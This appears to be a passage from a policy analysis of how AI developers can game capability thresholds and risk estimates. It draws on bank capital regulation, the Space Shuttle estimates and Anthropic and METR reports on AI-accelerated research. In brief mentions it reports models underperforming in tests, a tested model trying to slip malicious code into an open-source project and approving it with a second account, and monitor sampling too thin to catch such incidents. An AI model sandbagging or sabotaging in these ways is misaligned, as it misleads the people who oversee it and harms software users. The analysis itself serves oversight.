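Model B gets extra safeguards under any variant that allows tightening, but only if someone has estimated its risk. A tightening rule therefore needs at least a rough estimate for every model, including those below the threshold. The estimate also shows how much protection to add. To reduce Model B's risk from 3 in 10,000 to the limit of 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to cut serious attempts from three a year to one, or the chance that safeguards fail from 50 percent to about 17 percent. Better filters would do little once anyone can download the model and remove them, so the practical choice may be to keep the weights private.

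If a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, the rule should require less certainty to add a safeguard than to remove one. If Model B's estimate is as uncertain as Model A's, there is about a 78 percent chance that Model B's risk is above the limit, but a regulator that required 95 percent confidence before adding safeguards would not add any.

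## How each rule can be gamed

The comparisons so far are based on the assumption that developers test and estimate in good faith. But a developer that knows its precedence rule also knows which result will cost it money or cause delay. It can game the rule by changing how it reaches a judgement, so that the result improves while the danger stays the same. It rarely has to lie, because testing and estimating both involve many small choices that a reasonable person could make either way, and it's enough if most of them favour the developer.

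### Bending the threshold verdict

The simplest method is weak elicitation, because each restriction on a test has an innocent explanation, such as cost. These restrictions can lower scores considerably. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a test of software vulnerabilities. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 30 percent on a similar test. It might test a single agent and report a score of 8 percent, with a comfortable safety margin, when a team of agents built on the same model would score about 34 percent.

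A developer can also test extensively but narrowly. A threshold for biological weapons may cover the whole process of making and using one. Tests that cover only the stages where the model is weak will support a "not crossed" verdict, and the developer can truthfully call its testing extensive. A model may also underperform in tests of its own accord, which distorts the verdict too.

Vaguely worded thresholds are easier to game. Newman and colleagues quote Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which found "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway". Anthropic's threshold was significant help with making and using such weapons. One reader could conclude that a lot of help with some steps is significant help overall, and another that a novice would still fail at the remaining steps. Anthropic did not have to choose, because it applied the stricter safeguards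 as a precaution, but a developer in a hurry would prefer the second reading. Developers don't always take the reading that favours them. OpenAI could have relied on the word "many" in its definition of Critical to keep GPT-6 Astra below the threshold, but it did not.

Finally, a developer can redefine the threshold as a model approaches it. Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before the standard first applied to a model, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework while it decided whether Astra was Critical. Neither fact proves bad faith, because a new model often exposes faults in an old definition. A developer therefore tends to have its best reasons for changing a definition when it also has the most to gain from the change.

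Newman and colleagues mainly object that one company controls all of these choices. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, and that a revision in the next few months might reach the full threshold. Google had already sped up its work on safeguards. Newman and colleagues welcome the disclosure, but they criticize the fact that Google alone decided how to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and how to respond. This gave Google an opportunity to game the rule, but they do not show that it did so.

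### Bending the risk estimate

A risk estimate has more inputs than a threshold verdict, so it can be manipulated in more ways. One way is to leave out scenarios, since a route to harm that nobody lists adds nothing to the total. Suppose a model has six routes to harm, each with a risk of 0.4 in 10,000 a year. The total is 2.4 in 10,000, above the limit of 1 in 10,000 used for Models A and B. If the analysis covers only two of the routes, the total is 0.8 in 10,000 and the model passes. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their models, so an outsider would struggle to tell a deliberate omission from ordinary practice.

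Another way is to choose kind assumptions. Model B's 3 in 10,000 came from three serious attempts a year, a 50 percent chance that safeguards fail and a 0.0002 chance that the help leads to disaster. Suppose the developer argues for two attempts, 35 percent and 0.00014. The product is then

2 × 0.35 × 0.00014 = 0.98 in 10,000

which is just under the limit. Each input has fallen by about a third or less, and nobody has the data to show that any of the new values is wrong.

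Untested safeguards can lower the estimate even more. Before anyone has tried to defeat a new monitor, a developer can assume that it will catch 90 percent of the attacks that get past the filters, which cuts the estimate to a tenth of what it was. The 90 percent figure might also hold only for ordinary attacks, while the attacks that beat the filters are the ones most likely to beat the monitor too.

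The developer can also keep revising the risk estimate until it falls under the limit. Suppose the true risk is twice the limit, and an honest estimate is within a factor of ten of the truth 90 percent of the time. A single estimate has about a 31 percent chance of falling under the limit. If analysts redo the estimate until one does, they have a 67 percent chance of clearing the model within three tries. Real revisions repeat some of the same errors, so the true chance would be lower. Even if every estimate is honest, choosing when to stop biases the result.

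A risk limit encourages all of this. Koessler and colleagues argue against such limits partly because they create an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and in favour of them partly because they prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. The two effects go together, because a developer that can't move the limit can meet it only by reducing the risk or the estimate, and reducing the estimate is usually easier.

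### What German banks did with their own risk models

The best evidence on how institutions behave under such a rule comes from banking, where loans go bad often enough for researchers to check the estimates. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. Banks generally want to hold less of it. Under the standard method, a loan to a German company usually counted in full towards the requirement, except for any portion covered by collateral or guarantees. From 2007, the Basel II international agreement let banks use their own models instead. The lower a bank's estimate of the chance that a borrower would default within a year, the less capital it needed. This was close to an adjustment rule, with the standard method as the default.

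In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) studied the change using the German central bank's register of loans of at least 1.5 million euros. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample adopted the new method, but those banks held about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its estimates and others still under the standard method. The bank estimated the chance of default for both.

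| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Capital depends on the bank's estimate | Capital does not yet depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default within a year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average share of the loan that counts towards the capital requirement | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.9% | 7.7% |

The loans that banks rated as safer defaulted more often. The two groups of loans might have had different kinds of borrower, since banks moved the portfolios with the most data first. Behn and colleagues therefore also compared loans to the same company in the same year from two banks, one whose capital depended on its estimate and one whose capital did not. Both banks were estimating the same thing, because a company's chance of default does not depend on the lender or the collateral. Across the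 comparisons, estimates were 22 to 45 percent lower when capital depended on them.

Interest rates suggest that the banks knew they were understating the risk, because they charged more for the loans they had reported as safer, even to the same company in the same year. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because Behn and colleagues had to work out the rates from repayment records and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

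Two other results fit deliberate underestimation better than honest error. Under the capital formula, lowering a default estimate reduces the requirement most for safe borrowers. Cutting an estimate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent reduces the amount that counts towards the requirement by about 30 percent of the loan, while cutting it from 3 percent to 2.5 percent reduces it by only 8 percent. When capital depended on the estimate, banks underestimated defaults among the safer half of borrowers by about one percentage point more, with no significant difference among the riskier half. The gap between reported risk and actual losses was also wider at banks allowed to estimate more of the formula's inputs themselves.

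#### How far the evidence goes

The banks' estimates that determined capital were too low by about 0.8 percentage points, while those awaiting approval were about right on average. This is evidence against the explanation that the gap arose because banks were overcautious with the estimates awaiting approval, to please the supervisor. Banks with more discretion also did worse, though they should have done better if the problem was that supervisors held banks to rigid models that could not adapt to changing conditions.

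The study covers one kind of loan in one country, over five years that began during a financial crisis, and it infers the banks' motives from patterns in the data. The figures here come from the working paper. *The limits of model-based regulation*, the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022, also concludes that banks systematically underreported risk and that those with more to gain underreported it more.

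Before a supervisor approved a model, the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model neither overpredicted nor underpredicted defaults. The models passed that check while no capital depended on them, but their estimates were too low afterwards. If an AI developer publishes accurate estimates while they have no effect on its releases, a regulator should not expect them to stay accurate once its releases depend on them.

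### The floor under banks' models

Regulators answered with the output floor, part of the later Basel III agreement. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, an article on Risk.net, gives the rule: a bank's models cannot reduce its requirement below 72.5 percent of what the revised standard method would give. If M is the bank's total of risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, weighted for risk) according to its own models, and S is the total according to the standard method, the figure that counts is

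max(M, 0.725 × S)

Suppose S is 100 billion euros. A bank whose models give 80 billion can use that figure, but one whose models give 60 billion must use 72.5 billion and would gain nothing by lowering its estimates further. In AI terms, this is an adjustment rule that can relax the requirements only within bounds.

The floor limits gaming but does not end it. In the German data, the average share of a loan that counted was 49.0 percent under the banks' models and 61.6 percent under the standard method, a ratio of about 80 percent. A floor at 72.5 percent would not have constrained a bank with that ratio. The comparison is rough, because the two groups contained different loans and the standard method has since changed. But it is consistent with monitoring by the Basel Committee, which sets the international standards. The Committee found that the floor would have constrained 6 percent of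 banks at the end of 2021, and expected it to constrain almost a quarter of them by 2028.

According to a Basel Committee press release (2025), the floor was in effect in around 80 percent of the Committee's 27 member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025, though not everywhere at full strength. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2026), a summary of a panel of regulators and bankers, reports that the EU brought in most of Basel III in January 2025. Britain will start in January 2027 and still plans to have the full floor in place by 2030.

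The United States may become stricter about banks' internal models. Proposals from March 2026, summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026), would abolish the "advanced approaches" that rely on these models and require the largest banks to use a single set of standardised methods. The rules were not final on December 1, when the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision said she expected to finish them shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

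In the EU, the argument has moved from the banks' estimates to the floor itself. The French regulator wants to change the floor permanently, and supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting (Wilkes 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*). Of the options Walker (2026) compares in *Rewriting the output floor*, making the EU's transitional relief permanent would give banks the biggest cut by 2033.

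The case for softening the floor is serious. A senior French official argues that supervisors have already dealt with the unexplained variation between banks by reviewing and repairing the models (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). If so, much of the floor's remaining cost falls on loans that really are safe. An industry speaker on the Eurofi panel complained of this effect on low-risk mortgages and loans to highly rated companies. But a regulator on the same panel said that lobbying by large international banks often drives national departures from the Basel rules. A bound protects against manipulated estimates only as long as efforts to relax it fail.

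### Where each rule puts the pressure

The example of 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, can show what gaming does under each precedence rule. With honest work, the threshold test flags 8 of the dangerous models and the risk estimate flags 7. Suppose that when a developer games one of these judgements, it misses half of the dangerous models it would otherwise have flagged, and that the errors of the two judgements are still independent. The table gives the average number of dangerous models that escape extra safeguards.

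| Rule | Honest work | Verdict bent | Estimate bent | Both bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor that ignores estimates | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Floor that an estimate can raise | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Trigger | 4.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Unrestricted adjustment | 3 | 3 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

If the floor ignores estimates, a developer can game the rule only by influencing the threshold verdict, because it can't use a later estimate to argue its way out. If an estimate can raise the floor, a developer with a dangerous model that both the verdict and the estimate would catch must distort both. But weak elicitation often distorts both at once, so the last column is more realistic for that rule, and overlapping errors could push the figure above 3.9.

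A trigger rule gives a developer reason to influence first the threshold verdict and then the risk analysis, and the developer needs only one of them to come out in its favor. But it has less reason to dispute the verdict, as with Astra, so it probably focuses on the analysis, which outsiders see least.

Under an unrestricted adjustment rule, a developer has an incentive to underestimate risk, as the German banks did. It will also submit the estimates that help it and drop the others without disclosing them, which leaves the defaults in force in those cases. A regulator would then see a series of low estimates and might conclude that the defaults are too strict.

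The German results suggest that the shape of the rule also matters, because banks understated risk most where a small change in the estimate saved the most capital. Under a single yes-or-no limit for AI, a developer gains from lowering its estimate only when that moves it from just above the limit to just below. Safeguards that increase gradually with the estimated risk would reduce the gain from a small understatement, but they would give every developer some reason to understate.

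### Remedies and their limits

Outside testing is the most direct remedy for a biased verdict. Newman and colleagues point out that food and drug manufacturers aren't allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety, and they want independent bodies to help set AI thresholds as well as test for them. They don't count cross-industry initiatives as clearly independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all their funding. Even a well-funded tester depends on the developer for access and for time, which the UK's AI Security Institute lacked with Astra. A tester who gets only the finished product, with its safety training and filters in place, also can't tell what an attacker could do after removing them.

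Outside review of estimates is harder still. German supervisors certified each bank's models, inspected banks on site and required yearly checks against actual defaults, yet the estimates were too low in every year that Behn and colleagues studied. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, which is a lot for a supervisor to follow. An AI analysis may have far fewer inputs, but a reviewer would lack the most useful check, a record of outcomes. Behn and colleagues could detect an error of less than one percentage point because they had tens of thousands of loans and a steady supply of defaults.

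A regulator might find indirect evidence instead. The German banks' interest rates revealed that they were understating risk, because underpricing a risky loan would have lost them money. An AI developer also makes decisions where underestimating a danger would hurt it, such as how much insurance to buy or which of its own staff may use a model. If it tells the regulator that the risk is negligible but tells its insurer something else, the regulator has grounds to ask why.

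Fixing assumptions in advance removes many of the choices a developer could use to lower its risk estimate. Before testing starts, the developer could publish the list of scenarios, the number of attempts and the tools that testers will use, and examples of what vague words such as "significantly" cover. It could also agree to give untested safeguards no credit and to keep every version of the estimate, with the reason for each change. Keeping every version is the best protection against revising the estimate until it falls below the limit, because a reviewer can see that earlier versions were above it.

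Fixing the assumptions in advance can make the estimate less accurate. A new model may create a route to harm that was not on the list, or testers may find a better way to draw out its abilities partway through testing, and a developer that sticks to its plan would ignore what it has learned. A sensible compromise is to apply changes that raise the estimate immediately but require an outside review before applying changes that lower it. Fixing the assumptions also doesn't help if they were too optimistic from the start, which is a risk because the developer usually writes them.

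A safety margin helps against a manipulated result, and Newman and colleagues recommend adequate margins, but the margin has to be larger than the distortion. If better tools can multiply a score by 4.3, a model at the dangerous level would still score below a threshold set at half that level if its developer tested it with the weaker tools.

Bounded relaxation limits the harm from a manipulated estimate even if no one detects the manipulation. AI safeguards can't be added up on a single scale as capital can, so a regulator couldn't require 72.5 percent of them. It would have to name the safeguards that stay whatever the estimate, perhaps security for the model's weights and monitoring of its use. The output floor also has an advantage over a developer's own rule, because it is a fixed share of what the regulators' standard formula produces. In AI, the default requirements depend on a capability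 test that the developer usually runs itself. If weak elicitation puts a dangerous model below the threshold, the safeguards that no estimate can remove never apply to it.

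## When the risk estimate is too confident

A risk estimate can be much too low even if the analysts were honest and careful. They may know less than they think, so the range they put around the estimate is too narrow. Their reasoning may also contain a mistake that none of them noticed, which can make the whole range wrong.

### One range, two results

Suppose Model A's analysts are 90 percent sure that its yearly risk of a mass-casualty event is between 1 in a million and 5 in 10,000. Their uncertainty again follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, called a lognormal distribution. The limit is still 1 in 10,000. The median, which the true risk is equally likely to be above or below, is

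√(0.000001 × 0.0005) ≈ 2.2 in 100,000

This is less than a quarter of the limit, so Model A passes. The mean also depends on the width of the curve, σ. The top of the range is 500 times the bottom, and a 90 percent range covers 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the middle, so

σ = ln(500) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 1.89

The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median times e^(σ²/2), a factor of about 6 here. This gives a mean of about 1.3 in 10,000, so Model A fails. The analysts hold the same beliefs in both cases.

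If the limit is meant to control how often disasters happen, the mean is the right figure. A regulator that approved a thousand models with this uncertainty should expect 0.13 disasters a year, based on the mean, rather than the 0.022 implied by the median. The median would be the same even if every value above the limit were ten times higher, so it doesn't reflect how far above the limit the risk might be.

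But the mean depends heavily on values for which nobody has evidence. About 60 percent of it comes from the 5 percent chance that the risk is above 5 in 10,000. Those values are outside the range the analysts gave and come from the lognormal assumption. If the analysts thought the risk could not exceed 5 in 10,000 and moved the top 5 percent of the probability to that value, the mean would fall below the limit.

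| Figure compared with the limit of 1 in 10,000 | Value for Model A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.2 in 100,000 | Passes |
| Mean | 1.3 in 10,000 | Fails |
| Mean, if the risk cannot exceed 5 in 10,000 | 8 in 100,000 | Passes |
| 95th percentile | 5 in 10,000 | Fails |

A rule based on the mean also favours analysts who claim to know more, even when a wider range would be more accurate. If Model A's analysts had kept the same median but claimed to be within a factor of ten of the truth, the mean would be about 6 in 100,000 and the model would pass. It fails only if the range extends more than about a factor of 17 in each direction.

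### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Even a wide range assumes that the analysis is broadly right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when experts put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they are really giving its probability if their argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. In their example, the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a catastrophe if there is a flaw is also 1 in 1,000. The probability of a catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure.

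Now take an AI model with an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the limit. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the argument is unsound, and that the risk would then be 1 percent. The total is

0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 5 in 10,000

which is five times the limit. About 98 percent of this comes from the second term, so refining the original estimate would make almost no difference. Even an estimate of zero would leave the total at 5 in 10,000.

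Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into those in the background theory, in the model built from it and in the calculations. For an AI risk estimate, the theory might be that serious harm comes only from people who misuse the system. The model would be the list of routes to harm and the inputs for each. If the theory and the model each had a 2 percent chance of being inadequate and the calculations had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the argument would have about a 5 percent chance of being unsound.

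Those rates are not pessimistic compared with error rates in published research. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study estimating that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. In another study, about 11 percent of statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. An AI risk estimate that relies on guesses about attackers is unlikely to be more dependable.

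The correction matters most when the original estimate is very low, and it barely changes an estimate of 10 percent. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. Any realistic chance of a mistake in the physics is far larger than that, so the figure means little more than that the disaster is impossible if the theory is right.

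#### Are the extra numbers just guesses?

The main reply is that nobody knows how likely an argument is to be unsound, or how high the risk is if it is unsound. Different guesses at these two numbers give very different total risks, even when the original estimate is 1 in 100,000 each time.

| Chance that the argument is unsound | Total if the risk is then 0.1% | Total if the risk is then 1% |
|---|---|---|
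| 1% | 2 in 100,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| 5% | 6 in 100,000 | 5.1 in 10,000 |
| 20% | 2.1 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |

The highest total is about a hundred times the lowest, and the model passes in two of the six cases. Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values are unlikely to be available, but argue that crude ones are still useful. Leaving out the second term amounts to assuming that the analysts can't be wrong, which is a worse guess than a crude value. They also answer the objection that an error could just as well mean the risk is lower than estimated, pointing out that the risk can't be much lower when the estimate is already close to zero.

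A more serious problem is that a fixed correction could block every model. With a 5 percent chance of a flaw and a 1 percent risk if there is one, no model could get under the limit, however safe it was. The correction therefore has to depend on the model, and the threshold verdict helps determine it. If a model really lacks a dangerous ability, a mistake about attackers or filters can do only limited harm, but that limit doesn't apply to a model above the threshold. A very low estimate therefore deserves less trust for a model like Model A, yet this is the kind of model for which a trigger or adjustment rule would use the estimate to remove safeguards.

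A second, independent argument also reduces the correction. If each argument has a 5 percent chance of being unsound, there is a 0.25 percent chance that both are unsound. If the risk when both fail is still 1 percent, the total risk falls to about 3.5 in 100,000, which is within the limit. A second argument that relies on the same capability tests as the first would reduce the correction by much less.

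### The Space Shuttle estimates

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the January 1986 breakup of the shuttle Challenger, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. By the managers' estimate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day and lost one about every 274 years on average.

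NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011, and lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. That is one loss per 68 missions. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and 39 percent if the engineers' had been.

The engineers' figure was also a judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that those who warned about Challenger had no large statistical trials to draw on, and argues that decision-makers cannot avoid using imprecise and disputed probabilities. Even a crude correction would have helped a lot. Suppose an official had given the managers' reasoning a 90 percent chance of being sound and used the engineers' figure for the other 10 percent. The result would have been about 1 in 1,000, which is still too low but a hundred times higher than the managers' estimate.

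The shuttle example is famous because the confident risk estimate was wrong, so it doesn't show how often such estimates are wrong. The shuttle also flew often enough for people to discover the error, whereas analysts have no comparable record for AI catastrophes.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's 2026 risk reports show how hard it is to judge confidence without such a record. In February, Anthropic rated four kinds of catastrophic risk from its models. One was the risk that AI could automate research and development so well that technology, and AI in particular, would advance dangerously fast. Anthropic called this risk "very low", the only rating without a qualification such as "but not negligible".

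The reasoning was that Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, could not do all the work that research requires. The risk estimate therefore came almost directly from the threshold verdict, so the two could hardly disagree. Anthropic also expressed more confidence in the summary, where it described the model as "far from" full automation, than in the detailed section, where it wrote only that the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point.

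#### The survey of 16 employees

Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule much out. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

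The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 40 percent would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Even if everyone had chosen it, the result could not have supported a rating of "very low". Five employees at first gave a higher answer. After Anthropic contacted them, four agreed that the chance was below 50 percent. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

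METR had several other objections:

- The survey's opening told employees that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model needed a higher safety level.
- The heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see", which might have encouraged low answers.
- Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it received only summaries of those conversations.
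- In METR's own earlier trials, software developers had judged AI's effect on their work poorly.

METR also found a gap in the logic, since an AI model could be dangerous without automating everything. If AI ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction, progress might still accelerate enormously. In the terms of Ord and colleagues, this is a flaw in the model behind the estimate, so a better survey would not have fixed it.

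METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had shown that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it doing so. But METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. The conclusion held up because a second argument supported it, and some of the evidence for that argument did not exist when Anthropic chose the rating.

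#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By the August report, the threshold was a doubling in the pace of AI progress due to automated AI research, compared with the pace before AI had sped it up. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes Anthropic's view that a doubling would be a potential early warning. Anthropic most feared a far greater acceleration, equivalent to scaling up AI development by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year.

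Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe the speed had doubled. Anthropic rated the risk "low". Its best unreleased model, Model 2, could find the cause of 62.8 percent of difficult problems its researchers had already solved. Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent.

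Anthropic was less certain in the version it showed METR than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the same document that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

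Suppose the central estimate is 1.97 and the analysts are 90 percent sure that it is within a factor of 1.5 of the truth. The chance that the true figure is above 2 is then about 48 percent, which is much less firm than "not yet by a factor of 2" sounds. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower this chance, but not to a level most people would call a clear "no". Under the company's stricter rule from before February, a threshold counted as crossed if the company could not rule it out.

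#### METR's findings in November

METR published two documents on November 5. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low in mid-July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If so, they were in the same position as Model A, with a crossed threshold and a low risk estimate. METR's main doubt was about the threshold verdict.

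The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed 11 weeks of access to internal data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

| Basis for the figure | Acceleration |
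|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of a combined benchmark score | About 1.9 times (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times |

The range of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in the models' scores, so it too leaves out doubts about the method. Brinsa adds that METR thought most of the other assumptions fit the data about as well.

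Even a firm figure of 2 would not settle whether the threshold has been crossed, because the threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast, slightly below the threshold. But AI may already have been speeding up research during the earlier period, which would make its true effect larger. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

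Outsiders cannot resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. Mowshowitz notes that the benchmark estimate was about 1.7 using public data alone and about 1.9 with unreleased models added. He also notes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

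METR gave little weight to employees' impressions of how much the model helped them. In informal polls in October, employees said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, Brinsa reports. In its review of the February report, METR was concerned that a survey might understate what a model could do, but the October polls probably overstated the model's effect on progress.

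#### The threshold is met on expected progress

On November 10 Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allowed this because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration.

Anthropic changed its verdict from "not yet" to "met" in less than three months. The August verdict may still have been right, since the models had improved and the November verdict was a forecast. But the date the models reached the threshold matters because Anthropic had planned to complete several protections by then, including logging all critical AI development and using AI to check the logs for problems. Mowshowitz judged in August that the company was not close to finishing all of them. An overconfident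 "not yet" would have made this work seem less urgent than it was.

A threshold based on expectations gives a developer more time to prepare, but whether it has been met depends on a forecast, and forecasts can be as overconfident as risk estimates.

### Filters that were off for eleven months

The August report also showed that an earlier estimate had relied on a false assumption. In February Anthropic had rated the risk that its models would help people make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", partly because it assumed that classifiers blocked dangerous requests to its more capable models. But from May 2025 until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where outside workers rate and test the models, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026).

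About 50,000 people had this access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but often not well enough to stop even the less sophisticated attackers the safeguards were meant for. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the record of flagged exchanges, so there would have been no warnings whether or not anyone misused the access. In August Anthropic changed its February rating to "low".

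Anthropic later used another model to search the stored conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from safety testing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no concerning misuse in those 62. The company also argued that real help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated use. There was therefore probably no harm, but the February estimate had described safeguards that did not apply to a large group of users.

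This kind of failure makes it possible to replace a guess about "the risk if the argument is unsound" with a calculation. Model A's original estimate of 2 in 100,000 assumed that its safeguards would fail 2 percent of the time. If its filters were off without anyone noticing, and no other safeguard blocked the help, the risk would be

0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000

which is ten times the limit. With a 5 percent chance that the filters are off, the overall risk is about 7 in 100,000, and Model A still passes. With a chance above about 8 percent, it fails. The developer can lower that chance cheaply by sending test requests through every route of access and checking that the filters block them.

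Outside reviewers may miss such a fault if they see only the developer's analysis. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Reviewers working this way can find weak reasoning, but they are unlikely to discover that a filter is not running. The nuclear regulator had a similar problem judging the condition of the reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

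### Raising a rating because of uncertainty

Anthropic was more cautious with its estimate of the risk from misaligned models. Mowshowitz reports that it raised the rating from "very low" to "low" even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". In effect, it made the correction that Ord and colleagues recommend, but to a verbal rating instead of a numerical probability.

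ai.rud.is attributes the change mainly to tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 and other models internet access and removed some of their usual safeguards. In 10 of 122 attempts at one challenge, a model acted against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, it tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to approve the change.

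The higher rating was sensible, but nobody can tell how large the correction was. Mowshowitz notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. The new rating might mean twice the risk or a hundred times as much, so a regulator could not tell from it whether the models were now above a numerical limit.

A low number of incidents detected by Anthropic's monitoring is also less reassuring than it might seem. One monitor sampled only 0.2 percent of some internal traffic in which models used tools. If three incidents each took up a single exchange in that traffic, the monitor would have about a 0.6 percent chance of sampling at least one of them.

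### What each rule does with an overconfident estimate

An honest mistake in a risk estimate has the same effect on safeguards as deliberately understating the risk. The damage depends on the rule for resolving disagreements between the estimate and the capability threshold, and on whether the model is above that threshold.

| Rule | Model above the threshold | Model below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
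| Floor that ignores estimates | No effect; the safeguards stay | No effect; the estimate is not used |
| Floor that an estimate can raise | No effect; the safeguards stay | The developer omits safeguards that a better estimate would have added |
| Trigger | The analysis can wrongly clear the model | No effect; the analysis never starts |
| Unrestricted adjustment | The estimate can wrongly remove all the extra safeguards | The developer omits safeguards that a better estimate would have added |
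| Adjustment within bounds | The developer can wrongly drop some safeguards | The same omission, if the rule allows tightening |

A floor offers the best protection when the estimate is wrong and the threshold verdict is right, but only if the required safeguards work. Anthropic left off filters that its policy had required since May 2025, so the written floor did not prevent the gap.

A floor also offers no protection against an overconfident verdict of "not crossed". The correction for unsound reasoning applies to verdicts too. Suppose evaluators are 99 percent sure that a model is below the threshold if their tests are sound. There is a 15 percent chance that the tests missed something important, and in that case a 40 percent chance that the model has crossed. The overall chance of a crossing is

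0.01 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15 ≈ 7 percent

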